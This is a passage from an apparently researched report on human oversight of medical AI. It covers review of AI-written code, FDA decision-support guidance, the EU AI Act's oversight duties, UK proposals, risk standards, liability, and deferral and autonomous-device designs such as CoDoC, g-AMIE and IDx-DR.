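Code is easier to check than a hazard list because engineers can run it, but AI can produce more of it than they have time to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that makes business software, not medical devices. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer.

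By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its code changes as AI-authored. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. Reviews changed accordingly:

| Share of code changes with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
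| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, about two-thirds more changes received a human comment, but roughly four times as many received none. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled, so many changes probably got less attention. However, a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

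The company's quality measures didn't get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. For a medical device, these measures would also miss errors made earlier in the design. If nobody wrote a requirement for slow infusions, the pump's code could meet every written requirement and developers would have no reason to reverse it.

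IEC 62304 requires device makers to verify their software, but not necessarily to have a person read every code change. Where engineers do review the changes, they could face the same pressure, and a quick approval with no comment is recorded with the same signature as a careful one. A company that uses AI to write more code therefore also needs to plan more time for review.

### Defects and recalls

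The studies described here evaluate lists, documents and code. None compares defects or recalls between devices designed with AI and those designed without it, so they don't show whether AI-assisted design leads to more or fewer unsafe devices, which may be what a company cares about most.

Such a comparison would be difficult because researchers would need to know which documents AI had drafted, and companies might use AI first for simpler products or newer teams. Even when AI is part of the device, its role in an injury can be unclear. Gangopadhyay and colleagues mention TruDi, a surgical navigation system. After the manufacturer added AI-supported functions, people reported errors in locating instruments and injuries to patients, but the reports did not identify AI as the cause.

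An experiment would be quicker. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards in different ways, such as reviewing an AI draft or working independently before comparing results. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose testing AI on unpublished device designs and comparing its output with experts' analyses. They caution that these analyses will have gaps too, so a model that found every hazard in them could still miss others.

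### A drug maker that skipped the review

FDA has already warned a company, Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Michigan, for using AI to write documents without reviewing them, although the company made homeopathic drugs, not devices. According to the warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records. FDA told the company that it must review such documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules, and that failing to do so was a violation.

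Inspectors also found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation (showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should). The company replied that it hadn't known about this legal requirement because, in FDA's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the warning letter as the first time FDA cited a drug maker for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the action does not mean the agency is against AI.

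Purolea's problems went well beyond its use of AI. Inspectors found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Nobody properly reviewed the AI's documents, so we can't use the case to estimate how often competent reviewers miss errors.

The missing validation was much easier to catch than an unknown hazard in a new pump, because the regulations already required it and anyone who compared Purolea's procedures with them could have found the gap. FDA told the company that if it resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output. FDA also recommended hiring a qualified consultant, which may matter more than the sign-off, because a reviewer who had never heard of process validation would have approved the same documents.

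## What do device rules expect of the human reviewer?

FDA told Purolea that an authorised person had to clear any AI output, which added a check to work the agency already regulated. But in the US, software that clinicians use can be exempt from device regulation partly because a clinician can review its recommendations. EU law instead requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it. Neither the US exemption nor EU law sets a minimum share of the AI's errors that the reviewer must catch.

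### The US test for decision support

Congress created the exemption for clinical decision support in 2016, with the four criteria described earlier. It applies only to software for health professionals. If a program gives recommendations to patients or their carers, FDA considers it a device.

The fourth criterion is the one about the human reviewer, who must be able to check the basis for each recommendation independently. FDA recommends giving her:

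- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs, and why that information is relevant
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

FDA's examples show how small differences can change a product's status:

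| What the software does | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's data match published guidelines | Not a device | The clinician can review the basis |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without making clear which data it used | Device | The clinician can't review the basis |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | It gives a single output, but only one is clinically appropriate |
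| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is too urgent for a proper review |
| Highlights abnormalities in an image | Device | It analyses an image |

In FDA's mammogram example, the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the clinician has enough time and training to assess the evidence. The software is still a device because the clinician can't tell what information it took from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A developer who disclosed all this information could presumably sell the same algorithm without FDA review.

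The test therefore depends on what the clinician could check, even though the clinician may not check it. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who could read GPT-4's reasoning still followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they meet the fourth criterion, but doesn't specify what result would be good enough.

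### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, then reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can use it to see when FDA intends to act.

The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Crowell's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that, under the 2022 guidance, exempt software could not output a specific diagnosis or treatment. FDA still reads the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement. One of FDA's examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

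The developer will be the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, because the product can reach clinics without FDA review. But the old preference for lists had little evidence to support it. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five than when it gave a single diagnosis.

FDA also changed which criterion covers urgency. The 2022 guidance treated time-critical software as failing the third criterion, which requires software to support professionals and not replace their judgment. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for FDA, explains that urgency now counts under the fourth criterion. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so a sepsis alarm is a device under either version.

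FDA reasons that automation bias increases when there is too little time to consider other information. It cites one source for this, a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The claim is plausible, but clinicians can also be short of time when the patient's condition isn't urgent. The specialists in western China who spent about 15 seconds on each chatbot report were seeing ordinary outpatients. A program for such consultations could pass FDA's test because its intended use isn't time-critical, even if most of its users are in a hurry.

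*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the changes as incremental. *Clinical decision support* (2026), from the medical blog DocNotes, is less relaxed about them, arguing that the guidance meaningfully expands what can run without FDA oversight, provided the developer frames it as "support", avoids urgent uses and explains it well enough. Both can be right, since the legal test has barely changed but FDA has opened a route for single recommendations, and many developers will want to use that route.

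### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent certifier, known as a notified body, must assess it under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Article 14 then requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. It must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both.

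Article 14 lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do. Applied to the chest X-ray program, they might look like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the chest X-ray example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The radiologist knows that nobody tested the program on bedside films |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may search an unmarked film less carefully |
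| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that about two in three flagged films are false alarms |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can dismiss a mark or report a collapse the program didn't mark |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can switch off the program and read the films in their usual order |

The first duty depends on the manufacturer knowing its product's limits. The engineers who overlooked bedside films, for example, could not have warned the radiologist about them.

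The duty on automation bias is unusual because the Act names the problem directly. But clinicians can be aware of the bias and still be influenced by it. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. A manufacturer could meet this duty with a warning and a training module that have little effect on how many errors clinicians catch.

The power to override can also be weaker than it looks. In Toro-Tobon's example, the endocrinologist had to justify rejecting the AI's warning. Another part of the Act addresses some of this by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify how much time a radiologist needs for each film.

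### Which date applies, and do both laws still apply?

For most AI medical devices, these duties apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them by a year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amended Act sets this date for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education have an earlier date, 2 December 2027. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) notes that some medical devices may also fall into this second group. Software that triages emergency patients is one likely case, because the Act lists it separately.

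The AI Act and the MDR still apply together. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its requirements would not apply directly, but the final text kept them where they were. But certain AI Act requirements will be limited where the MDR already gives equal or better protection, according to the article on data and digital law in Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). The European Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027, so manufacturers don't yet know whether any part of Article 14 will be affected.

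MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, had wanted to go further, with a single route in which companies would meet the AI requirements through the MDR and the equivalent law for laboratory tests. It complained that industrial AI got an exemption while medical devices did not. The case for one route is reasonable, since proving the same point twice costs companies money without making the device safer. The case is weaker for human oversight, because the MDR has no equivalent of Article 14's list. MDR rules on risk and usability partly overlap with that list, but they don't name automation bias or a power to override.

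The debate continues as the EU also revises the MDR. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against using the reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act. Some of its members earn money by certifying devices, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

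### What the UK commission recommended

MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) sets out the recommendations that the UK commission made in September. They are advice to the government, which has yet to respond. An official summary, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, reports that the public broadly supports AI in healthcare on certain conditions, including "meaningful human oversight".

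The commission's main answer is to spread responsibility beyond the clinician. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have their own duties. When a hospital buys a product, the contract should state which risk controls each party has agreed to provide. The commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from bearing full responsibility once a product is in use.

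Suppose the maker of the chest X-ray program counts on a radiologist to check every unmarked film. Under such a contract, the maker would have to say so, and the hospital would have to agree to provide enough radiologists. A hospital that couldn't would find out before buying the program. This seems more useful than a general instruction to exercise clinical judgment, although a contract can't ensure that the radiologist checks well.

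The commission also recommends staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates British learner drivers display. Hospitals that can show they are ready would use a new product first, with extra risk controls, while the manufacturer gathers evidence for full authorisation. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and could be fined for breaking the rules.

These proposals respond to dissatisfaction with the current rules. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that 761 people and organisations answered the commission's call for evidence, and HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the result doesn't show what clinicians or the public think in general.

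### Where "a clinician will check" belongs

Device makers manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that sets an order of priority for risk controls. A manufacturer should first make the design itself safe. If that isn't enough, it should add protective measures to the device or the way it is made. Information for safety, such as warnings and training, comes last. The MDR sets much the same order. For bedside films, the choices might be:

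| Risk control | What the company could do about bedside films |
|---|---|
| Safe design | Train and test the program until it reads them reliably |
| Protective measure | Make the program detect them and refuse to give a result |
| Information for safety | Warn radiologists that the program may miss collapses on them |

The standard has no separate category for a clinician's check, so this report infers its place from the order of priority. On this interpretation, if the check appears only as a sentence in the manual telling radiologists to review every output, it is information for safety and belongs at the bottom of that order, because the program works the same way whether or not anyone follows the instruction.

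A check more clearly counts as a protective measure when the software enforces it. For example, the program might hold back a report until the radiologist has opened the image and entered her own finding. But it can't make her look for a collapsed lung once the image is open. So only the enforced step clearly counts as a protective measure, and the company needs separate evidence that radiologists catch errors when they perform it.

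In the invented example from the start, using the program made the radiologist miss two collapses that she would have found unaided. The device introduced that harm, so the manufacturer has to include it in the risk assessment. A manufacturer could object that the radiologist isn't a risk control, because she would have read the film anyway, the program gives her extra information, and the patient is no worse off when it misses a collapse. That argument is sound if the program doesn't change how she reads, but in this example it does.

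ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control works and to consider whether it creates new risks. A company that counts the clinician's check as a risk control therefore needs evidence of how often clinicians catch wrong outputs and how often they overturn correct ones. MHRA concluded that human review may not be a "fixed" safety control, which implies that the company needs to gather this evidence more than once.

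If a company guesses wrong about how often clinicians will accept the program's errors, it can greatly underestimate the risk to patients. Suppose the program makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 100 cases, and the company assumes that clinicians will accept only 5% of those errors. It would expect 5 errors to reach patients in every 10,000 cases. If clinicians actually accept 60%, 60 errors would reach patients.

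### What usability testing could prove

Manufacturers already run usability tests, in which representative users try a device in realistic conditions. For an AI device, they could plant errors in its output and count how many the users catch. But these tests are often small. FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, which is enough to reveal a confusing screen but not to show that the error rate is low.

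If 15 radiologists each see one wrong output and all of them reject it, radiologists' true rate of accepting wrong outputs could still be as high as 18%. At that rate, all 15 would reject the output about 5% of the time (0.82^15). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the company would need 59 rejections in a row. These should come from different radiologists, because answers from the same person are not fully independent.

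The company also has to test how reviewers respond when the AI is right. In the residual-error model, if the AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers accept 20% of its errors, review reduces errors only if reviewers overturn fewer than about 0.8% of its correct outputs. To confirm this, reviewers would have to see roughly 370 correct outputs and reject none of them. That is a lot for a usability test, but not for a reading study like those researchers have already run in pathology.

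If clinicians expected to find errors, even a large test would overstate how well they check in practice. A more realistic test would hide a few errors among many correct outputs and use clinicians who had worked with the product for months. The results would still apply only to that version of the AI and to similar working conditions.

Usability testing is still useful, but it is better at showing that human review has failed as a risk control than at proving that it works. If clinicians miss most of the planted errors when they are alert and expecting them, a company can't reasonably claim that clinicians will catch such errors on a busy night.

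### Does review keep a product's risk class low?

A charge related to Hardian Health's "crutch" complaint is that naming a reviewer gets a product into a lower risk class, where regulators require less evidence. An influential IMDRF framework from 2014 shows how this could happen. It sorts medical software into categories from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), according to how ill the patient is and what the software's output is for:

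| Patient's condition | To treat or diagnose | To drive clinical management | To inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software drives clinical management when, for example, it helps a clinician reach a diagnosis or decides which patients she sees first. It informs management when it adds information that won't lead to immediate action. If a company claims only that its software informs the clinician, the software moves from category IV to category II for critically ill patients, even if the algorithm is the same.

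The MDR is less explicit about lowering the risk class of software that only informs a person's decision. Its software rule puts most programs that inform diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above, with the class depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The rule already assumes that someone uses the information to decide. However, EU guidance on applying it draws on the IMDRF framework, so the distinction between informing and diagnosing can still matter.

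HTN reports that the UK's MHRA does not regulate some AI scribes as medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A scribe may still go beyond that role, as TORTUS's appeared to do in some real notes. The UK commission also found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the products' risks. It thinks some of these products may need more oversight.

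Defenders of lower risk classes reasonably argue that a wrong suggestion to an expert who has other information is usually less dangerous than a wrong action that a machine carries out by itself. If every program that looked up a guideline needed full approval, clinics would wait longer for useful tools and small companies might not build them. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would lower the class of some software (described in the medtech regulation article in Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, 2026).

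The weakness of this defence is that the class depends on the use the manufacturer claims, even though clinicians' actual use determines the danger. If clinicians follow nearly every recommendation, software that officially informs them is in effect making the decision. Regulators could test this by asking for the share of wrong outputs that users accept, and moving a product to a higher class if that share is large.

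### Who pays when something goes wrong

US courts have decided few cases on medical AI, so most of what is known about liability comes from legal analysis and experiments. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, reason that courts will judge physicians by the standard of care, meaning what a competent physician would have done. A physician who follows AI advice to depart from that standard is therefore likely to be liable if the patient is harmed, while one who rejects the advice and gives standard care should face less risk of liability, even if the AI was right.

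*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary people, who make up US juries, judge physicians who use AI advice. In the study, 2,000 US adults read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the physician.

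In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it. Telling them how often the AI was wrong tended to make them more lenient. Mock jurors read a short description instead of sitting through a trial with expert witnesses and other jurors, so these experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

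If radiologists expect juries to think this way, they have a reason to accept the AI's flags even when they disagree. In the invented example, the radiologist dismissed 77 of the program's 95 false flags, leaving 18. The law holds her responsible for checking the AI, and if fear of being sued led her to dismiss only half, about 48 would remain and 30 more healthy patients would have unnecessary tests.

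Sarah Townley of Medical Protection notes in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that the UK commission recognised the risk of clinicians becoming a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. She agrees with the commission that professionals should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the question, but ISO 14971 applies the same principle to hazards, dealing with a risk where someone can control it.

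EU law is moving some liability to manufacturers. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a clinician should have caught the error. But the patient still has to prove that the product was defective, and a company could argue that a program that misses 10% of collapsed lungs is working as its instructions describe.

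## Which divisions of labour make human oversight work better?

A manufacturer that can't rely on clinicians to catch most of an AI's errors can change how the clinicians and the AI divide the work. It can make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, give the AI and the clinician different cases or tasks, or let the AI act alone where its errors are rare enough. Each arrangement prevents some errors but leaves others uncaught.

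### Recording a judgement first

In the human-first pattern, the radiologist records her finding before she sees the program's marks, so she can't search a film less carefully because the program left it unmarked.

A stricter version limits what the AI can change afterwards. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a study in which two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers looked again, this time with the AI's marks. The AI could therefore add a recall but couldn't lead readers to drop one. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the Swedish readers missed cancers they had previously found because the AI's output led them to drop recalls. GEMINI's design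 saves no human readings and adds some.

Evidence that clinicians make better decisions when they answer before seeing the AI's output is weak. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first. In the French kidney trial, participants kept more than half of their wrong first answers even when GPT-5 had given them the right answer. When the AI is much better than the clinician, protecting her independent judgement also preserves her mistakes. Answering first seems best suited to tasks where the two are about equally good, or where the AI can only raise additional suspicions.

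Answering first also leaves the hospital with a record of the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and her final answer for each case. Once the hospital learns the correct answers for a sample of cases, it can count how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often she did the reverse. But the record is less useful if she enters her first answer without much thought, as she may when she knows that help is coming.

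### Deferral by confidence

Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to the AI and others to a person, usually according to the AI's confidence. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in Nature Medicine in 2023) describes the best-known example, CoDoC. CoDoC adds a small second program to an existing diagnostic AI that gives each image a score. The second program uses only that score to either accept the AI's answer or send the image to clinicians, who read it without AI.

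The obvious rule would be to defer whenever the AI is unsure. CoDoC instead defers at the scores where clinicians have done better than the AI in the past. To find those scores, it needs a set of old cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true result, such as a biopsy. The developers then choose a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, and CoDoC maximises:

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

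A higher λ puts more weight on finding disease. As an invented example, suppose a hospital applies the same idea to its chest X-ray program and considers a missed collapse as bad as ten false alarms:

| Program's score | If the program decides | If the radiologist decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 missed collapses (cost 20) | 1 missed collapse, 100 false alarms (cost 110) | Program |
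| Middle | 20 missed collapses (cost 200) | 5 missed collapses, 10 false alarms (cost 60) | Radiologist |
| High | 2 false alarms (cost 2) | 3 missed collapses, 1 false alarm (cost 31) | Program |

The cut-offs on either side of the middle range are hard to set because old cases include few people with the disease. For UK mammograms, the developers fitted the rule on 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. Many pairs of cut-offs would have fitted these cases equally well but failed on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few odd cases don't determine the cut-offs.

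Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 UK women, 414 of whom had cancer:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

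CoDoC reportedly produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers at the same rate of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians. The specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth, so the 25% presumably comes from a slightly different setting. With the last setting, CoDoC did better than both the readers and the AI, so it achieved complementarity without asking anyone to judge the AI's advice.

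The setting that finds more cancers is less impressive than it looks. The researchers counted its specificity as no worse than that of two readers, but they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points, enough for false alarms to more than double from 3.9% to 8.9% of healthy women. False alarms actually rose to 4.9%, or 10 more per 1,000 healthy women.

CoDoC also improved results for three of five commercial products that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, cutting false positives by 5–15%. For the other two, the researchers found that no deferral rule based on the AI's confidence could have helped significantly. Such a rule can work only if the AI's confidence score separates the cases where clinicians do better from those where the AI does better.

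CoDoC can also fail dangerously, because it can't distinguish two films with the same score. It can cope with an AI that is generally overconfident, since it learns from results how far to trust each score. But if the chest X-ray program gives a low score to a collapsed lung on a bedside film, the rule treats it like any other low-scoring film and no radiologist sees it. At one setting, CoDoC deferred only about 15 in 100 mammograms to a single UK reader, and nobody would have looked at the rest.

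### What followed CoDoC

No prospective trial of CoDoC seems to have followed. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings it tested as "hypothetical". Helen Salisbury of the University of Oxford, quoted in Analytics India Magazine, welcomed the work but warned that mammograms and tuberculosis checks involve fewer variables than most diagnoses.

The old records may also overstate how well deferral would work, because they come from clinicians who were reading every mammogram. If clinicians read only the difficult ones, cancer would be more common among the scans they saw, and the Swedish experiment suggests that they would flag more scans. A hospital would have to measure their performance again after introducing the rule.

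Simulations of simpler rules had predicted similar reductions in workload. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports one in which AI alone read the mammograms it classified as normal, reducing the workload by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of renal cancer in computed tomography* describes software for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The software classified clear cases itself and sent doubtful ones to a pathologist, reducing the workload by an estimated 57%.

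Researchers have since tested more cautious versions in breast screening. Under MASAI's triage, one or two people read each scan, depending on the AI's score. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluates arrangements in which the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first. If they disagree, a second person reads the scan. That person may catch a cancer that the AI flagged and the first reader missed, but may also miss it.

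How much work AI saves as a second reader depends on how often it disagrees with the first reader. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, conclude from a meta-analysis that triage consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection, but that replacing the second reader may "simply displace labour to the arbitration room". They want programmes to report the net number of human readings alongside sensitivity and recalls.

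### Separate roles

In *Beyond Assistance*, Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) argue that radiologists and AI should have separate roles instead of reading the same image together. They describe three ways to do this. The AI can go first, for example by gathering the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the hospital can divide cases between the AI and radiologists, as CoDoC does.

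Separating the tasks spares radiologists from deciding, on each film, whether to believe the AI's mark, but it moves the risk to the handover. If the AI omits a recent fall from the patient's history, the radiologist interprets the scan without knowing about the fall, and nothing on her screen shows that it is missing. The article argues for separate roles but doesn't test them, so the idea needs evidence from studies that divide a real task this way.

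### A study of AI intake and physician approval

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested one division of labour in simulated consultations. The system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but must not give them a diagnosis or a plan for their care. It then writes a note with possible diagnoses and next steps, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

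Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, performing each once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians, like g-AMIE, were not allowed to give advice. Experienced physicians reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
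|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Cases in which review improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The last row matters most for oversight. When physicians edited g-AMIE's notes, the diagnoses got better in 4 of the 60 cases and worse in 13. The same reviewers did more good where the drafts were weaker, as the residual-error model predicts. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this pattern could also be a form of regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to the average when measured again. They acknowledge that oversight "did not reliably improve" diagnostic quality.

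Reviewers' edits did tend to improve the follow-up plans. Reviewers could also consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented or got wrong, which suggests that people catch errors more easily when they can compare a draft with its source. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Checking the transcript would have revealed that mistake, but it would not have revealed a question that g-AMIE had never asked.

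Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

Vedadi and colleagues caution against treating the study as a contest between AI and clinicians. They designed the workflow around the AI, and the clinicians had no training in it. Physicians normally form and share a diagnosis as they talk, so forbidding this may have disrupted their reasoning. The consultations were text-only and used actors and cases with known answers, and the reviewers couldn't contact patients directly. A single rater judged whether each consultation contained advice, and Google's own Gemini model scored the diagnoses in the third row. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

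Even so, the results show that requiring a physician's approval can keep her legally in charge of a decision without improving it. A clinic might still want her approval for other reasons, but it should measure the effect of the physician's edits before counting her approval as a safety measure.

### Devices that act without review

Some devices act without a clinician reviewing each case. The FDA authorised the first, IDx-DR, in 2018. It checks retinal photographs of adults with diabetes for one disease, diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. If it finds more than a mild form, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient returns for another test in a year.

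No clinician was there to correct the device, so the evidence had to come from its performance alone. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites, with staff who were new to the camera. The device had to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, targets set before the trial, and it achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. This is a more direct test than most copilots face, because the results did not depend on a doctor's skill or use of the advice.

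The device still misses about 13 in 100 people with the disease. Specialists see the patients it flags, so they can correct its false alarms, but nobody reviews the patients it clears. The main protection for those it misses is the next annual test, which helps because the disease usually develops slowly. An annual test would be much less useful for a fast-developing condition such as a collapsed lung. The device also doesn't look for glaucoma, but a person looking at the same photographs might notice signs of it.

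Skin Analytics' DERM assesses images of skin lesions for cancer and can clear harmless ones without a dermatologist. Hardian Health cites it as a product whose outputs clinicians can rely on directly. In the EU, DERM is in class III, the highest risk class. In 2025, England's health technology assessor, NICE, supported its use in the NHS on condition that more evidence is collected. A missed melanoma can spread before anyone looks again, so DERM needs more follow-up than annual eye screening, where the next screening can catch a missed case.

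Oxipit's tool, which reports normal chest X-rays by itself, is in class IIb, one class below class III. Sample audits that replace human review have to be large to find rare errors. Suppose a program clears 50,000 films a year and wrongly clears 1 in 1,000, or 50 patients. An audit of 1,000 random films would find one error on average, and more than a third of such audits would find none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, auditors would need to check about 3,000 films and find no errors.

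Auditors can learn more from the same effort by oversampling films the program is likely to have misread, such as bedside films and those it cleared by a narrow margin. They should review these films mixed with ones the program flagged, so that they don't know which it cleared. The hospital can also check whether patients whose films the program cleared later returned with a disease it should have found.

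A device can work between full human review and none by acting alone only on the clearest cases. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the example of software that rules out prostate cancer on MRI scans. The software sends uncertain scans to a radiologist, and staff can do the same if an image is poor or the output doesn't seem to fit it. This reduces unreviewed errors, but it depends on either the software or the staff noticing that something is unusual.

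### Measuring the four conditions

Wherever a person still reviews the output, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) set four conditions, which Duke Health lists as knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, adds that it isn't enough for a safeguard to exist, and that it has to work in the conditions where patients need it. A hospital can check this by measuring each one:

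| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether reviewers can identify cases the product handles badly | Radiologists don't know that nobody tested it on bedside films |
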